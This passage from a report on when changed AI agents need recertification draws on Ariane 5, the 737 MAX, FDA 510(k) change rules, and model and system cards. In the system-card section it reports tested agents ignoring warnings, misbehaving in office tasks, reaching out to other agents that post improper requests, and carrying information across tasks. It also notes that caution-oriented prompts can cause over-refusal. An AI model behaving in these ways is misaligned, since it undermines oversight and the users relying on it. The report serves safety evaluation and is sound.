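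The FAA order set similar limits on reusing evidence from an earlier project. The agency would not allow reuse if the new use went outside an approved range of data, and the applicant had to examine every open problem report from the earlier product. Unmodified software could also need a new assessment. The order's example was an air data computer, which calculates altitude and speed from air pressure. It had been approved for small piston aircraft flying below 14,500 feet, and a company wanted to install it on a business jet that flies at 50,000 feet.

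A language model is also a component sold for many uses. But while the supplier of a brake sensor can state a time limit, a model provider can't state in advance which prompts and tools the model will behave safely with. The clinic therefore has fewer assumptions it can check and has to run more of its own tests.

### Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to software that had worked on Ariane 4.

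Ariane 5 had two identical units that measured its position and movement, one active and one as a backup. Part of their software aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for a while after lift-off so that the crew could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds. This was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need the feature because it prepared for launch differently, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change working software.

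The function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that might cause an error in such conversions. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, because they believed those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were also trying to keep the computer's workload below 80%.

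Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in its flight. This made a value too large for the software to convert, so the backup unit shut down. The active unit ran the same software, so it also shut down within a fraction of a second. The main computer then read the active unit's error message as flight data and turned the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

An analysis that began with changed lines of code would have found little to retest, because the rocket had changed but the software was almost the same. According to Furniss, who covered the inquiry for Flight International, the unit had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches. However, none of those flights tested whether the value would also stay small on Ariane 5's path.

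The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the unit had no traceable requirement that the new flight path would have violated. Engineers simulated the complete Ariane 5 flight many times, but they used software in place of the real units and never tested the unit itself on that path. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board thought there were valid technical reasons for this, but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. It concluded that a ground test of the real unit with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault.

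ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* lists two measures that would also suit agents. One is to run complete tests with as much real equipment and realistic data as possible. The other is to run no software function in flight unless it is needed. Under the second measure, the clinic would remove tools its agent no longer uses, even if they have never caused trouble.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

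US rules let a manufacturer certify a new version of an aircraft as a change to an old one. Under 14 CFR 21.101, the changed parts and the parts they affect must normally meet the latest safety regulations, while unaffected parts can stay under earlier ones. Older regulations can also apply if the change isn't significant, or if meeting the new ones would be impractical or add little safety. Boeing certified the 737 MAX this way in 2017, under a mix of regulations going back to 1967.

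The Boeing 737 MAX had a new flight-control function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It repeatedly did so in error on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing first designed MCAS for a particular high-speed maneuver, then adapted it to improve handling at low speeds as well. AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned* reports that the adapted version could command 2.5 degrees of movement in roughly ten seconds, up from about 0.6 degrees. Boeing made this change after the FAA's initial review, and it did not trigger another safety assessment.

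Boeing's hazard analysis rated an unintended MCAS movement as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigation of the first crash, concluded that this rating did not require Boeing to analyze the failure more rigorously (quoted in AirInsight). As a result, Boeing did not test the full 2.5-degree movement or repeated activations in a simulator, according to AirlineRatings.

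The analysis also relied on Boeing's assumption, which followed FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds. The crew on the first flight took longer, and the US National Transportation Safety Board found that pilots' responses in the accidents did not match Boeing's assumptions. The assumption about response time would have needed testing even if MCAS had never changed.

JATR, a team of US and foreign aviation experts, reviewed the certification. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing did not consistently update its hazard and safety assessments as the design changed. The description of MCAS was scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of documents for the previous 737. Boeing also reused some design data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without examining closely enough whether they suited the whole new aircraft.

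The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product rule. The rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or how pilots would respond. The panel recommended assessing every change at the level of the whole aircraft, including its crew.

It also matters who decides whether a change is significant. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* reports that, according to a government inspector general, the FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes. Boeing did not list MCAS as one, so the FAA did not focus on it. The same problem could arise if an agent's developer labels a wider permission as a minor update. For example, the clinic might rate a wrong cancellation as a small harm when its agent can cancel only one appointment at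 a time, then keep that rating after letting the agent cancel a whole day's appointments at once.

### Tracing changes through an agent

If the clinic uses a language model to run its booking software, the model becomes a new node in the dependency graph. Arrows lead to it from everything that can put text into its context, and lead from it to every message it writes and every tool call it chooses. The table shows what several changes can then affect.

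| Change | Claims enforced by software | Claims about the model's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Faster date parser with identical results | No double booking | None, if the results really are identical |
| Date parser that returns different slots | No double booking | All |
| Wider access for the database account | Only the patient's own record opens | All, because new records can enter the context |
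| New sentence asking the agent to be friendlier | None | All |

Change-impact analysis works well for the middle column because engineers can trace the dependencies in a tool's code and list exactly what a permission allows. Tracing data flow can also reveal a danger without any test of the model. For example, if the clinic's new email tool bypasses the outgoing filter, an engineer can find the unfiltered path from the software's connections without knowing how often the model would use it.

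The method is much less useful for the last column. Every test of the agent's behavior includes its instructions, so if one sentence changes, safe selection chooses all of those tests. Engineers can't inspect the model to show that a request to be friendlier has no effect on how it handles medical questions. In their work on safety cases, Lee and colleagues argue that such behavior often can't be traced from the designers' intentions to particular parts of the design. The result of the analysis, that anything might have changed, is correct but doesn't help the clinic choose what to test first.

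The conditions for safe selection are also not met, because an agent may give different answers to the same request and things other than the clinic's code can change.

Engineers can sometimes limit how much of the system a change affects. If a separate sub-agent writes the reminders, a change to its instructions affects only its own calls and whatever reads its output. If ordinary software accepts only a date and a time from the sub-agent, it can pass very little to the rest of the system. This is close to partitioning. Separate headings within one prompt don't isolate instructions in the same way, because the model still processes all the text together.

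Regulators normally required software development tools to be deterministic, but the FAA order accepted a tool whose output varied if engineers could establish that every possible variation was correct. Tools that affect the final program on the aircraft still had to meet the stricter definition of deterministic. The clinic could handle its agent's unpredictable output in a similar way, by letting the agent propose appointments in any sequence and having ordinary software reject any that overlap. Evidence about double booking would then still hold after a prompt edit, although evidence about the agent's manner would not.

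A version of the rule about ranges already tested could work for prompts too. If the clinic tests four complete sets of instructions before certification, it can later switch between them without repeating the tests, provided nothing else has changed. But wording doesn't have a range the way a control setting does, so good results for a short version and a long one are weak evidence of how a medium-length version would perform.

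### Comparing each version with the last

Lee and colleagues suggest relying less on tracing and more on comparison. Their "continuous-evolution pattern" is a template for a safety case that engineers revise with every update. Its main claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U", and it rests on four kinds of support:

- The team followed a formal procedure for making and, if necessary, reversing the change.
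- Safety tests show no statistically significant decline from the previous version or from another reference system.
- Measurements from live use stay within limits that the team set beforehand.
- A record shows that someone checked and approved the updated safety case.

This approach suits language models because the clinic can run the same requests through both versions and compare the results without anyone having to understand why a new sentence changed the agent's behavior. The dated records also make it harder to keep an old hazard rating after a design change, which was part of the problem with MCAS.

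But finding no statistically significant difference in this comparison isn't evidence that nothing got worse. Suppose the old version leaked records in none of 500 messages and the new one did in five. If the versions were equally safe, a difference at least that large would occur about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). This misses the usual 5% threshold, so the update would pass even though the new agent leaked records in 1% of the messages. Passing would be even easier with fewer messages. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem by requiring the team to show that any decline is smaller than a fixed margin. Lee and colleagues use one in a different template, for systems that have no agreed right answers.

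Small declines can also add up over successive updates, so the clinic should keep the originally certified version as a second reference for as long as it can run it. As with the GPT-4o update, comparing the versions can't reveal a harm that none of the tests measure.

The pattern has little practical evidence behind it so far. The paper's case study applies the other template to a system that assesses bids for government contracts. On 200 artificial bids, the inconsistency between reviewers averaged 2.8% when one was an AI and 3.0% when both were human, a difference of less than one bid. The study did not follow the system through an update.

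The paper also allows some reasoning close to the reasoning that failed on Ariane 5. In one example, a new diagnostic tool counts as safe by analogy because only its interface differs from that of a tool hospitals have used safely for two years. The researchers warn, though, that such analogies get weaker as the systems or their surroundings differ more. With a language model, a new interface can change the text in the model's context, so a team would need to test the new tool before relying on the old one's record.

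## Recertification of medical devices after a change

A diagnostic tool like that one may legally be a medical device. In the United States, its manufacturer has to decide before each change whether to submit the device to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. The FDA has published advice on this decision since 1997. The version for software includes two dozen worked examples and is one of the most detailed models for deciding when a changed agent needs a new certification.

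### What the law asks

Most AI-enabled devices reach the US market through a premarket notification, or 510(k). The American Hospital Association puts the share above 96%, according to the trade magazine 24x7. In a 510(k), the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, and the FDA clears it.

Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a manufacturer needs a new 510(k) if it makes a major change to a device's intended use, or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". It can't sell the changed version until the FDA clears it.

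The word "could" makes this test stricter than it may look. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) tells manufacturers to assess the risks first and use their routine tests only to confirm a decision not to submit. If a result is unexpected, they have to reconsider that decision. If the risk assessment shows that the change could have a significant effect, they need a new 510(k) even if the new version passes every test.

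A manufacturer will probably need a new 510(k) even if it changes its software to make the device significantly safer. The same rule makes sense for agents, because a prompt meant to make an agent more careful can also make it refuse harmless requests more often.

Manufacturers must still review, test, approve and document smaller changes under the FDA's quality system rules, and an FDA inspector can ask for the records. The manufacturer initially decides which kind of change it has made, much as Boeing did with MCAS. The 2017 guidance isn't binding, but the regulation it explains is.

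### Four questions about a software change

The FDA arranged its advice as a flowchart. Its examples include several pairs of similar changes with different outcomes.

| Question | Change that passes | Similar change that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Does it only restore the cleared specification? | A blood analyzer mixes up records because of a coding error, and the manufacturer fixes the code | The same fault comes from a badly worded requirement, so the specification has to change too |
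| Does it add or alter a risk of serious harm? | A brain monitor stops showing one measurement | The monitor shows a new measurement, which could be wrong and mislead a doctor |
| Does it need a new or altered safeguard against serious harm? | A surgical robot calculates its movement better but keeps the same safety limit | The robot may move further before it stops |
| Could it significantly affect clinical performance? | An analyzer works 5% faster because samples reach the needle sooner | It works 20% faster because samples have less time to react |

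The second analyzer fix only moves on to the next question. The other three changes in the right-hand column need a new 510(k).

Before any of these, the manufacturer checks whether the change only strengthens cybersecurity. If so, the manufacturer probably just has to document it. Closing an unused network port on an agent's server would usually qualify. A new prompt instruction to ignore commands in documents probably wouldn't, even though its purpose is security, because the model would process it with every patient's message and might change some of its responses.

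The second question covers repairs that return the device to what the FDA cleared. For an AI agent, this question helps only if the specification is precise. If the specification says "the agent rejects appointment requests with an invalid patient number," engineers know what behavior to restore, but they could justify almost any edit under "the agent is helpful and careful."

On the risk question, a change is likely to require a new 510(k) only if it meets all three of the FDA's criteria. It must create or alter a hazard, a hazardous situation or a cause of one. The possible harm must be serious, meaning it could require medical treatment, cause permanent impairment or kill. And the cleared device must not already control the risk effectively. Manufacturers judge how serious the harm is before taking their safeguards into account.

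The probability of harm is harder to judge. Software faults are usually systematic, meaning the same input triggers the same fault every time, so ordinary failure statistics don't apply. If a manufacturer can't estimate the overall probability of harm, the FDA tells it to assess risk by severity alone. Testers can measure an agent's failure rate only on the messages they thought to write, so severity is often the safer guide for agents as well.

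Safeguards get their own question because changing one can weaken it. Splitting an infusion pump's single blockage alarm into two more specific alarms calls for a new 510(k). Printing the patient's name on every page of a report that already carries an ID number doesn't, because the old safeguard was sufficient. By the same reasoning, adding a second filter to an AI agent whose first filter works would need only a record, while adding a first filter because testers found dangerous answers would need a submission. The submission could delay a badly needed safeguard, although the manufacturer could withdraw the unsafe function while it waited.

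The last factor is clinical performance, such as how quickly and reliably the device does what doctors use it for. A better algorithm for detecting dangerous heart rhythms in intensive care needs a new 510(k) because it changes which rhythms set off the alarm, but a "snooze" button for a low-risk alarm on a dialysis machine doesn't need one.

The amount of code changed matters little in deciding whether a device needs a new 510(k). Changing a company logo may mean editing many parts of the program without affecting safety. Completely rewriting a core algorithm may require a new 510(k) even if the manufacturer promises the same performance.

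### Side effects and accumulated changes

Two of the principles behind the flowchart are especially useful for agents. First, manufacturers must look for unintended consequences. The FDA's example is an operating system upgrade that affects the device's drivers or forces changes to other components.

The FDA considers side effects of a software change more likely in loosely organized code without clear boundaries than in software that engineers planned as separate modules. An agent's prompt is an extreme case of loose organization, since the model processes instructions, notes and documents together. On this view, a one-line prompt edit is more likely to have side effects than a one-line edit to a program with well-isolated modules.

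The other principle is that the manufacturer must compare a changed device with the version the FDA cleared, not with the version just before the change. Suppose the FDA clears version 1, and the manufacturer then releases versions 2, 3 and 4, documenting each change without a new 510(k). It has to compare version 5 with version 1. If all the changes since clearance add up to a significant one, it needs a new 510(k), even if the latest change is tiny. The manufacturer must also assess simultaneous changes both separately and together. Assessing them together might catch the mistake made by the two engineers at the clinic, who each removed one of two protections because they were relying on the other protection.

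When the manufacturer does submit a new 510(k), it must also describe the earlier changes that would have appeared in the first one, so the FDA sees the whole difference.

If an agent is built on a hosted model, the provider may have shut down the model that the cleared version used, so the manufacturer may have to make this comparison with saved replies from that version.

### Illustration: three changes to a triage agent

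The clinic's booking agent is probably not a medical device, since it does administrative work. Suppose instead that a company sells an agent that the FDA has cleared to read patients' messages, ask about their symptoms and tell a nurse how urgent each case is. The outcomes below come from applying the 2017 questions to this invented product, not from any FDA decision.

| Question | Reworded prompt: ask fewer questions | New edition of the medical guidelines | New tool: order blood tests |
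|---|---|---|---|
| Security only? | No | No | No |
| Restores the cleared specification? | No | No | No |
| New or altered risk of serious harm? | Yes, unless the nurse would catch a missed emergency | Possibly, if old and new advice conflict | Yes, through wrong or missing orders |
| New or altered safeguard? | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes, such as approval by a nurse |
| Significant effect on clinical performance? | Likely | Likely | Likely |
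| Probable outcome | New 510(k), unless the company can justify two "no" answers | New 510(k) | New 510(k), and possibly a new intended use |

The company wants the agent to ask fewer questions because patients are giving up before the end. But a shorter interview might not reveal that a headache came on suddenly, which can be a sign of bleeding in the brain. The cleared product may already control that risk if a nurse reads every message promptly, whatever the agent recommends, but not if nurses read the "urgent" messages first and leave the others until the next day.

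Some prompt edits look much safer, such as changing "Hello" to "Good morning". The company could reasonably decide that this won't significantly affect safety, then run its usual tests to confirm that. Edits in between are harder to judge. Asking the agent to be warmer, for example, might make it reassure patients who should be worried. Under the FDA's approach, a company that believes a change could be dangerous has to submit it even if the test results are good. A cautious company would therefore have to submit many prompt edits that a less cautious one could call cosmetic.

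The new guidelines will change the agent's advice in some cases, as intended, so it will probably need a new 510(k). But waiting for clearance would leave patients with outdated advice.

With the ordering tool, the agent starts a medical procedure as well as informing a nurse. The software flowchart doesn't cover changes of intended use, so the company would also have to consult the FDA's general advice on device changes. If no similar device were already on sale, the company couldn't rely on substantial equivalence.

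### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that knows it will update its guidelines every year can ask for permission once by including a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission for each. The EU's AI Act also allows for changes planned in advance.

The FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients. Final guidance for AI-enabled devices followed in December 2024, and the agency reissued it in August 2025. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts, which might look like this for the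 triage agent:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of the modifications | Replace the guidelines with the next edition from the same publisher, and change nothing else |
| Modification protocol: how to develop, test and release them | Run 900 cases written by doctors, 300 of them emergencies. Release the update only if the agent recognizes all 300 and sends at most 2 percentage points more of the other patients to emergency care |
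| Impact assessment | Old and new advice might conflict, so delete the old edition first and search for leftover copies |

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the consultancy Innolitics, quotes the firm's founder, who compared these plans in a public hearing to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code, "but you're getting your tests pre-approved".

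In February 2020, for example, the FDA authorized Caption Guidance with a plan for later changes. The software helps a nurse or other user take usable ultrasound images of the heart. The rule for this type of device, 21 CFR 892.2100, requires the manufacturer to specify how large a change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and to set the metrics and acceptance criteria for testing changes within the plan. The manufacturer could use such a plan to improve the guidance, but not to turn the product into one that diagnoses heart disease.

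That limit applies generally, because changes under a plan have to stay within the device's intended use. The triage company probably couldn't include its ordering tool. The changes also have to be specific enough to test, and "improve the prompt as needed" is too vague for that. Any change outside the plan has to go through the ordinary questions.

A pass mark agreed in advance is weaker if the company can keep testing new versions. An agent that misses 1% of emergencies has about a 5% chance of getting all 300 test cases right. If the company tries 20 such versions and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new cases for each one. This matters more for prompts than for most medical software, because an engineer can write 20 versions of a prompt in an afternoon.

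### The European test

In the European Union, private organizations called notified bodies certify most devices above the lowest risk class. For the highest-risk devices, Annex IX of the Medical Device Regulation requires the notified body to approve any change that could affect the device's safety and performance or the conditions for its use. Unlike the American test, this one does not require the potential effect to be significant, so it can apply to smaller changes.

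The phrase "significant change" matters most for older devices, which may stay on sale under their old certificates for a limited time as long as their design and intended purpose don't change significantly. A manufacturer that makes a significant change has to certify the whole device under the current rules, which gives it a strong reason not to change old software, even when it could make that software safer.

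### The FDA's paper on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by October 19. The paper sets no new rules, and the FDA left open whether it has the legal power to do everything the paper discusses.

The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer would cause. According to Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device companies, the agency's examples include a device that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection, which would rank lower in risk than one that starts emergency drug treatment for a stroke.

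The agency also says manufacturers should test "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", not the language model alone, which is close to certifying a configuration. The ten proposed groups of tests include repeated runs, rephrased questions and long conversations. An agent would fail if it refused too much or gave in to manipulation. One group, only for agents, would test whether they plan within safe limits, notice when a tool has gone wrong and stop for human approval before doing something irreversible.

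After a change, the manufacturer could repeat the tests it ran before the device went on sale and compare the results. A predetermined change control plan is one way to arrange this. The agency hasn't decided which changes manufacturers could handle through their own quality systems, and has asked the public for comment.

#### When the supplier changes the model

In a simple example from the 2017 advice, a company buys a blood oxygen sensor for its patient monitor, and the supplier releases a new version. The sensor's specifications for collecting and processing data stay the same, but the monitor's software has to recognize a new version number, so the company updates the software and documents the change.

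That works because the FDA can rely on the sensor's specification, but a language model's answers have none. The discussion paper does not resolve this problem. According to Covington, the FDA asked what contracts and technical controls manufacturers could use to detect and respond to a supplier's updates.

Innolitics recommends negotiating with the model provider for pinned versions and advance notice of changes. In October 2024, it asked the FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to catch unexpected model changes. Like the clinic's daily check, the nightly test could miss a change that affects only rare cases.

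The FDA's other idea is a voluntary, confidential file in which a model developer would describe its model, including its known failures in healthcare and any commitment to announce updates. Device manufacturers could refer to the file in their applications with the developer's permission. The file wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its device is safe. The agency acknowledged that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. A clinic that uses an agent for non-medical tasks has even less leverage, since no regulator is requesting the information on its behalf.

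#### Less testing before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and checking for drift. The agency asked whether other AI agents could do some of this monitoring.

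Innolitics strongly supports the idea. It argues that a study before sale tests only one version of the model on one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. The point about versions is a good one because a provider may have replaced the model by the time a long study ends.

However, reviewing a sample finds rare errors slowly. Suppose the triage agent has 10,000 conversations a month and gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000. If clinicians review a random 1% of conversations, they have about a 10% chance of seeing a dangerous answer in a given month. On average, the agent would give about 100 dangerous answers before the clinicians saw one. They could find them sooner by focusing on conversations that mention symptoms such as chest pain, but that works only for dangers they already know about. For errors this serious, monitoring can add to testing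 before release but not replace much of it.

UpDoc's product, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, avoids part of the problem. It uses a language model for a narrow task under a clinician's supervision, and Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol. If the company changed the model, the new one might misinterpret what a patient says, so the company would have to test the conversation again. But evidence that the protocol follows its medical rules correctly could remain valid, as could the evidence for the clinic's restricted database account.

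#### The comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the companies that make the tools are best able to evaluate them.

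Business groups worry more about new burdens. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging a device's risk by its independence and consequences, but doesn't want the FDA to turn this into a new system of device classes. It warns that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products that fall just on the less strictly regulated side. The Chamber wants tests of particular tasks, such as recognizing when a patient needs urgent care, in place of broad claims about a device's "competency". Such tests would also help after a change, because a company can trace a new tool's effect on recognizing emergencies more easily than its effect on general medical competence.

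These disagreements also arose earlier, when the FDA asked how to monitor AI devices in real use. Healthcare Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, and device companies preferred the existing rules.

### One intended use and one manufacturer

The US system depends heavily on a device having a stated intended use, which determines what the manufacturer has to test and which changes require a new review. An agent that accepts any message can go beyond its intended use without a change to its software. For example, a patient might book an appointment and then ask whether her chest pain can wait until Thursday. If the agent says yes, it is giving medical advice, even if its stated intended use doesn't include that.

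The FDA seems to recognize this. Innolitics reports that the agency would judge realistic conversations as a whole, because a chat that begins with general information can end by telling the patient what to do. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make such an answer less directive. The clinic therefore needs evidence that its agent stays within its claimed purpose, and has to renew that evidence when a prompt or model change might affect it. The claim would depend less on the model if ordinary software passed any message that mentioned symptoms to a nurse, although the software would miss symptoms described in unexpected words.

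The other assumption is that one manufacturer controls the changes. The regulation applies when the person selling a device is "about to" change it significantly. This only works if somebody has a chance to assess the risks before the change. The triage company has that chance when it edits its prompt, but there may be none when the model provider updates a safety filter, the agent saves another note, or a pharmacy replaces the agent that the triage agent talks to.

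The company could restore some control by pinning the model, locking the prompt and letting clinics add only documents from an approved list. It could also treat anything beyond the limits it tested, such as a fuller memory, as a change that needs a decision. Making developers responsible, as the provider groups want, would give them a reason to do both. But a clinic has to be able to add some of its own text if the agent is to know its opening hours, referral rules and local emergency numbers, and someone at the clinic then has to check that text.

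## Model cards, system cards and certificates tied to a configuration

Anyone checking the text a clinic adds needs to know which text the manufacturer tested. More generally, to tell whether a certificate has lapsed, people need records of both the configuration the testers examined and the configuration in use today. The record of the tested configuration must also link each test result to the parts of the agent it depended on. If it contains only "passed safety tests, March 2026", the clinic can't tell whether an email tool added in April affects any of the test results.

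For years, developers have published records of tested models, called model cards and system cards. More recently, researchers have proposed certificates that lapse when the agent changes or when too much time has passed.

### The original model card

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that a developer publishes with a trained model. Its nine sections are model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

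Several sections of a model card help a reader notice that old results no longer apply. The model details include a date and a version. In the intended use section, the developer names the expected uses and users, and the uses that are out of scope. The factors section covers conditions that might change how well the model works, such as the people in a photograph, the camera or the lighting, and the developer has to state which of them the tests covered.

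One of the paper's two examples is a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its card rules out using the model to detect emotions, because the people who labeled the training pictures judged only facial expressions. A shop that bought the model to measure customer satisfaction could tell from the card alone that this use was excluded.

The smile detector took in a picture and returned an answer. Its version and test conditions described most of what could change, because it had no tools, memory or editable instructions. An agent can have all three, so its record needs many more entries.

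### A system card that covers a new harness

Developers of leading models now publish longer system cards, which also cover safeguards around the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, addresses a change of harness in an appendix added on September 29. The appendix covers "dots", agents that keep Astra working continuously. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, follows up on tasks by email, text message and Slack, and often hands work to sub-agents. Dots run the same model in a different harness, which has a new time budget setting that guides how long the agent works.

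OpenAI ran new tests for some claims and relied on the main card for others.

| Subject | Evidence for dots |
|---|---|
| Malicious emails | New test in the dots harness: no successful attack in 100 runs of 500 emails each |
| Severe misbehavior in office work | Existing test adapted to the dots harness: 0.84%, slightly lower than in Codex |
| Ignoring a warning | Existing test repeated with time budgets from 4 minutes to a simulated year: 15% to 17%, about the same as before |
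| Blocking misuse | Same requests through both harnesses: 92% blocked in each for exploit development and red-teaming |
| Dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking | Reference to the results for Astra |

Dots differed from Codex in more than the harness. They also had their own policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, and their harness gave that policy a higher priority than Codex gives its own. The 0.84% is therefore a result for the combination of harness and policy. In another test, agents could come across a message board where other agents had posted improper requests. In the results OpenAI published a week earlier, Astra tried to communicate in 27% of the runs in which it found the board. Dots never did, probably at least in part because their policy restricts contact with outside agents. If OpenAI relaxed that policy, the result would no longer be good evidence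 of how Dots behave.

The most useful result for spotting a lapse is from a test of whether dots keep to each task's limits when they do many tasks in a row. With five tasks between the first and the last, 8.6% of runs included a moderate violation, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten in between, the share was 19.7%. OpenAI found no severe violations. An always-on agent could easily do ten tasks in a day, so a customer can tell that a month of use goes well beyond the tested range. The card doesn't estimate the violation rate after 100 tasks.

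Relying on the main card for dangerous capabilities is easier to defend for cybersecurity than for biology and chemistry. OpenAI already rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its framework, so a better harness can't raise the rating. The rating for biology and chemistry is "High", one level lower. Keeping it there assumes that an agent with more time and tools can't do much more than OpenAI had already measured, and OpenAI gives no argument for this in the appendix. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI does explain why it didn't run the most demanding biology tests on GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model. Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, on all the easier ones.

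The appendix doesn't list any changes that would make its results out of date. A note from September 9 warns more generally that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The results are also hard to match to an exact configuration, because the appendix compares dots with "the Codex harness" without giving a version, and OpenAI updated that harness when it launched Astra. The card itself has changed too. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because of a mistake in the test configuration, so a hospital that had relied on the card would need to know which version it had read.

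### One card for two configurations

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two configurations of the same model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which differ in their safeguards. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

For the previous pair, Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behavior in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar, "given that they are the same underlying model". This inference is reasonable for replies that Fable generates itself. But one of Fable's safeguards switches to an Opus model when it detects certain requests, and testing Mythos provides no evidence about how Opus responds to them.

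That safeguard had replaced an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this pair is dated June 9 and was revised by June 11. According to Anthropic's changelog, the revision added a new description of the safeguard and removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the old version. Someone evidently knew that the footnote depended on the old safeguard. If a record showed which safeguard each result depended on, customers could do the same check. The June 11 revision also changed the label "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections, so for two days readers could have credited those results to the wrong configuration.

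Most agents have far less documentation. For the *2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, Leon Staufer and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents. Only four had a system card for the agent itself, and the developers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests.

### From a mismatch to a decision

If a card is detailed enough, the clinic can use it to find how its own agent differs from the one described, but not to determine which differences matter. Suppose the clinic's dot has done 60 tasks since it started, and its browser is one version newer than the one OpenAI used. The first mismatch probably makes violations more common and the second probably has no effect, but the clinic needs either a test or an understanding of the cause to justify treating them differently. In Cho and Gupta's terms, a mismatch can make the transfer of old evidence unresolved.

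A card is also useful only if someone rereads it after each change. The clinic's supplier could revise a tool, and the card would look the same.

### A hash of the tool list

Software can make the comparison every time the agent acts. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a certificate that stops working when the agent's tools change. It relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file or a list. The same input always gives the same hash, and in practice any edit gives a different one. At certification, software computes

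$$H^{\text{cert}}=\text{SHA-256}\big(\text{canonical}\{(id_i,\,ver_i,\,h_i,\,P_i)\}\big)$$

For each tool *i*, the list contains its name, its version, a hash *h* of its source code and its permissions *P*. "Canonical" means the software always writes the list in the same order and format, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Before the agent can use a credential, such as the password to the patient database, software recomputes the list's hash from the installed tools. If the hash has changed, the software denies access until a person or organization authorizes the new list. For ten tools, the calculation takes about five millionths of a second.

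Zhou deliberately leaves the conversation, the user's preferences and the agent's memories out of the hash. These change all the time and influence which of the possible actions the agent chooses. The tools, permissions and model version determine which actions are possible, and they change rarely. A tool's definition and a user's message are both tokens inside the model, but they have different roles in the software around it. Zhou calls this the separation of capability from context. A change in capability requires a new authorization, while changes in context only require records that nobody can secretly alter.

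A certificate tied to this hash suits claims about what an agent can do or has permission to do. It doesn't fully cover claims about how the agent behaves, because a growing memory can make an agent leak more secrets while its tools stay the same. The hash also leaves out the agent's standing instructions, so the certificate would still match if an engineer deleted "never discuss another patient".

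Capability is also harder to separate from context when a tool is general-purpose. An agent that can run any program can gain a new ability by writing a program, without any change to its tool list. Zhou acknowledges this and suggests either sandboxing such a tool or monitoring what the agent does with it.

#### False alarms

The hash is also too sensitive to harmless edits. If a programmer corrects a typo in a comment in the calendar tool's code, the hash changes and the agent loses its access, just as if somebody had installed a payment tool. Zhou reports catching all seven simulated attacks, with no false alarms in 90 runs of a group of agents. But those were ordinary runs, apparently with unchanged tools, so they don't show how often routine maintenance would stop an agent.

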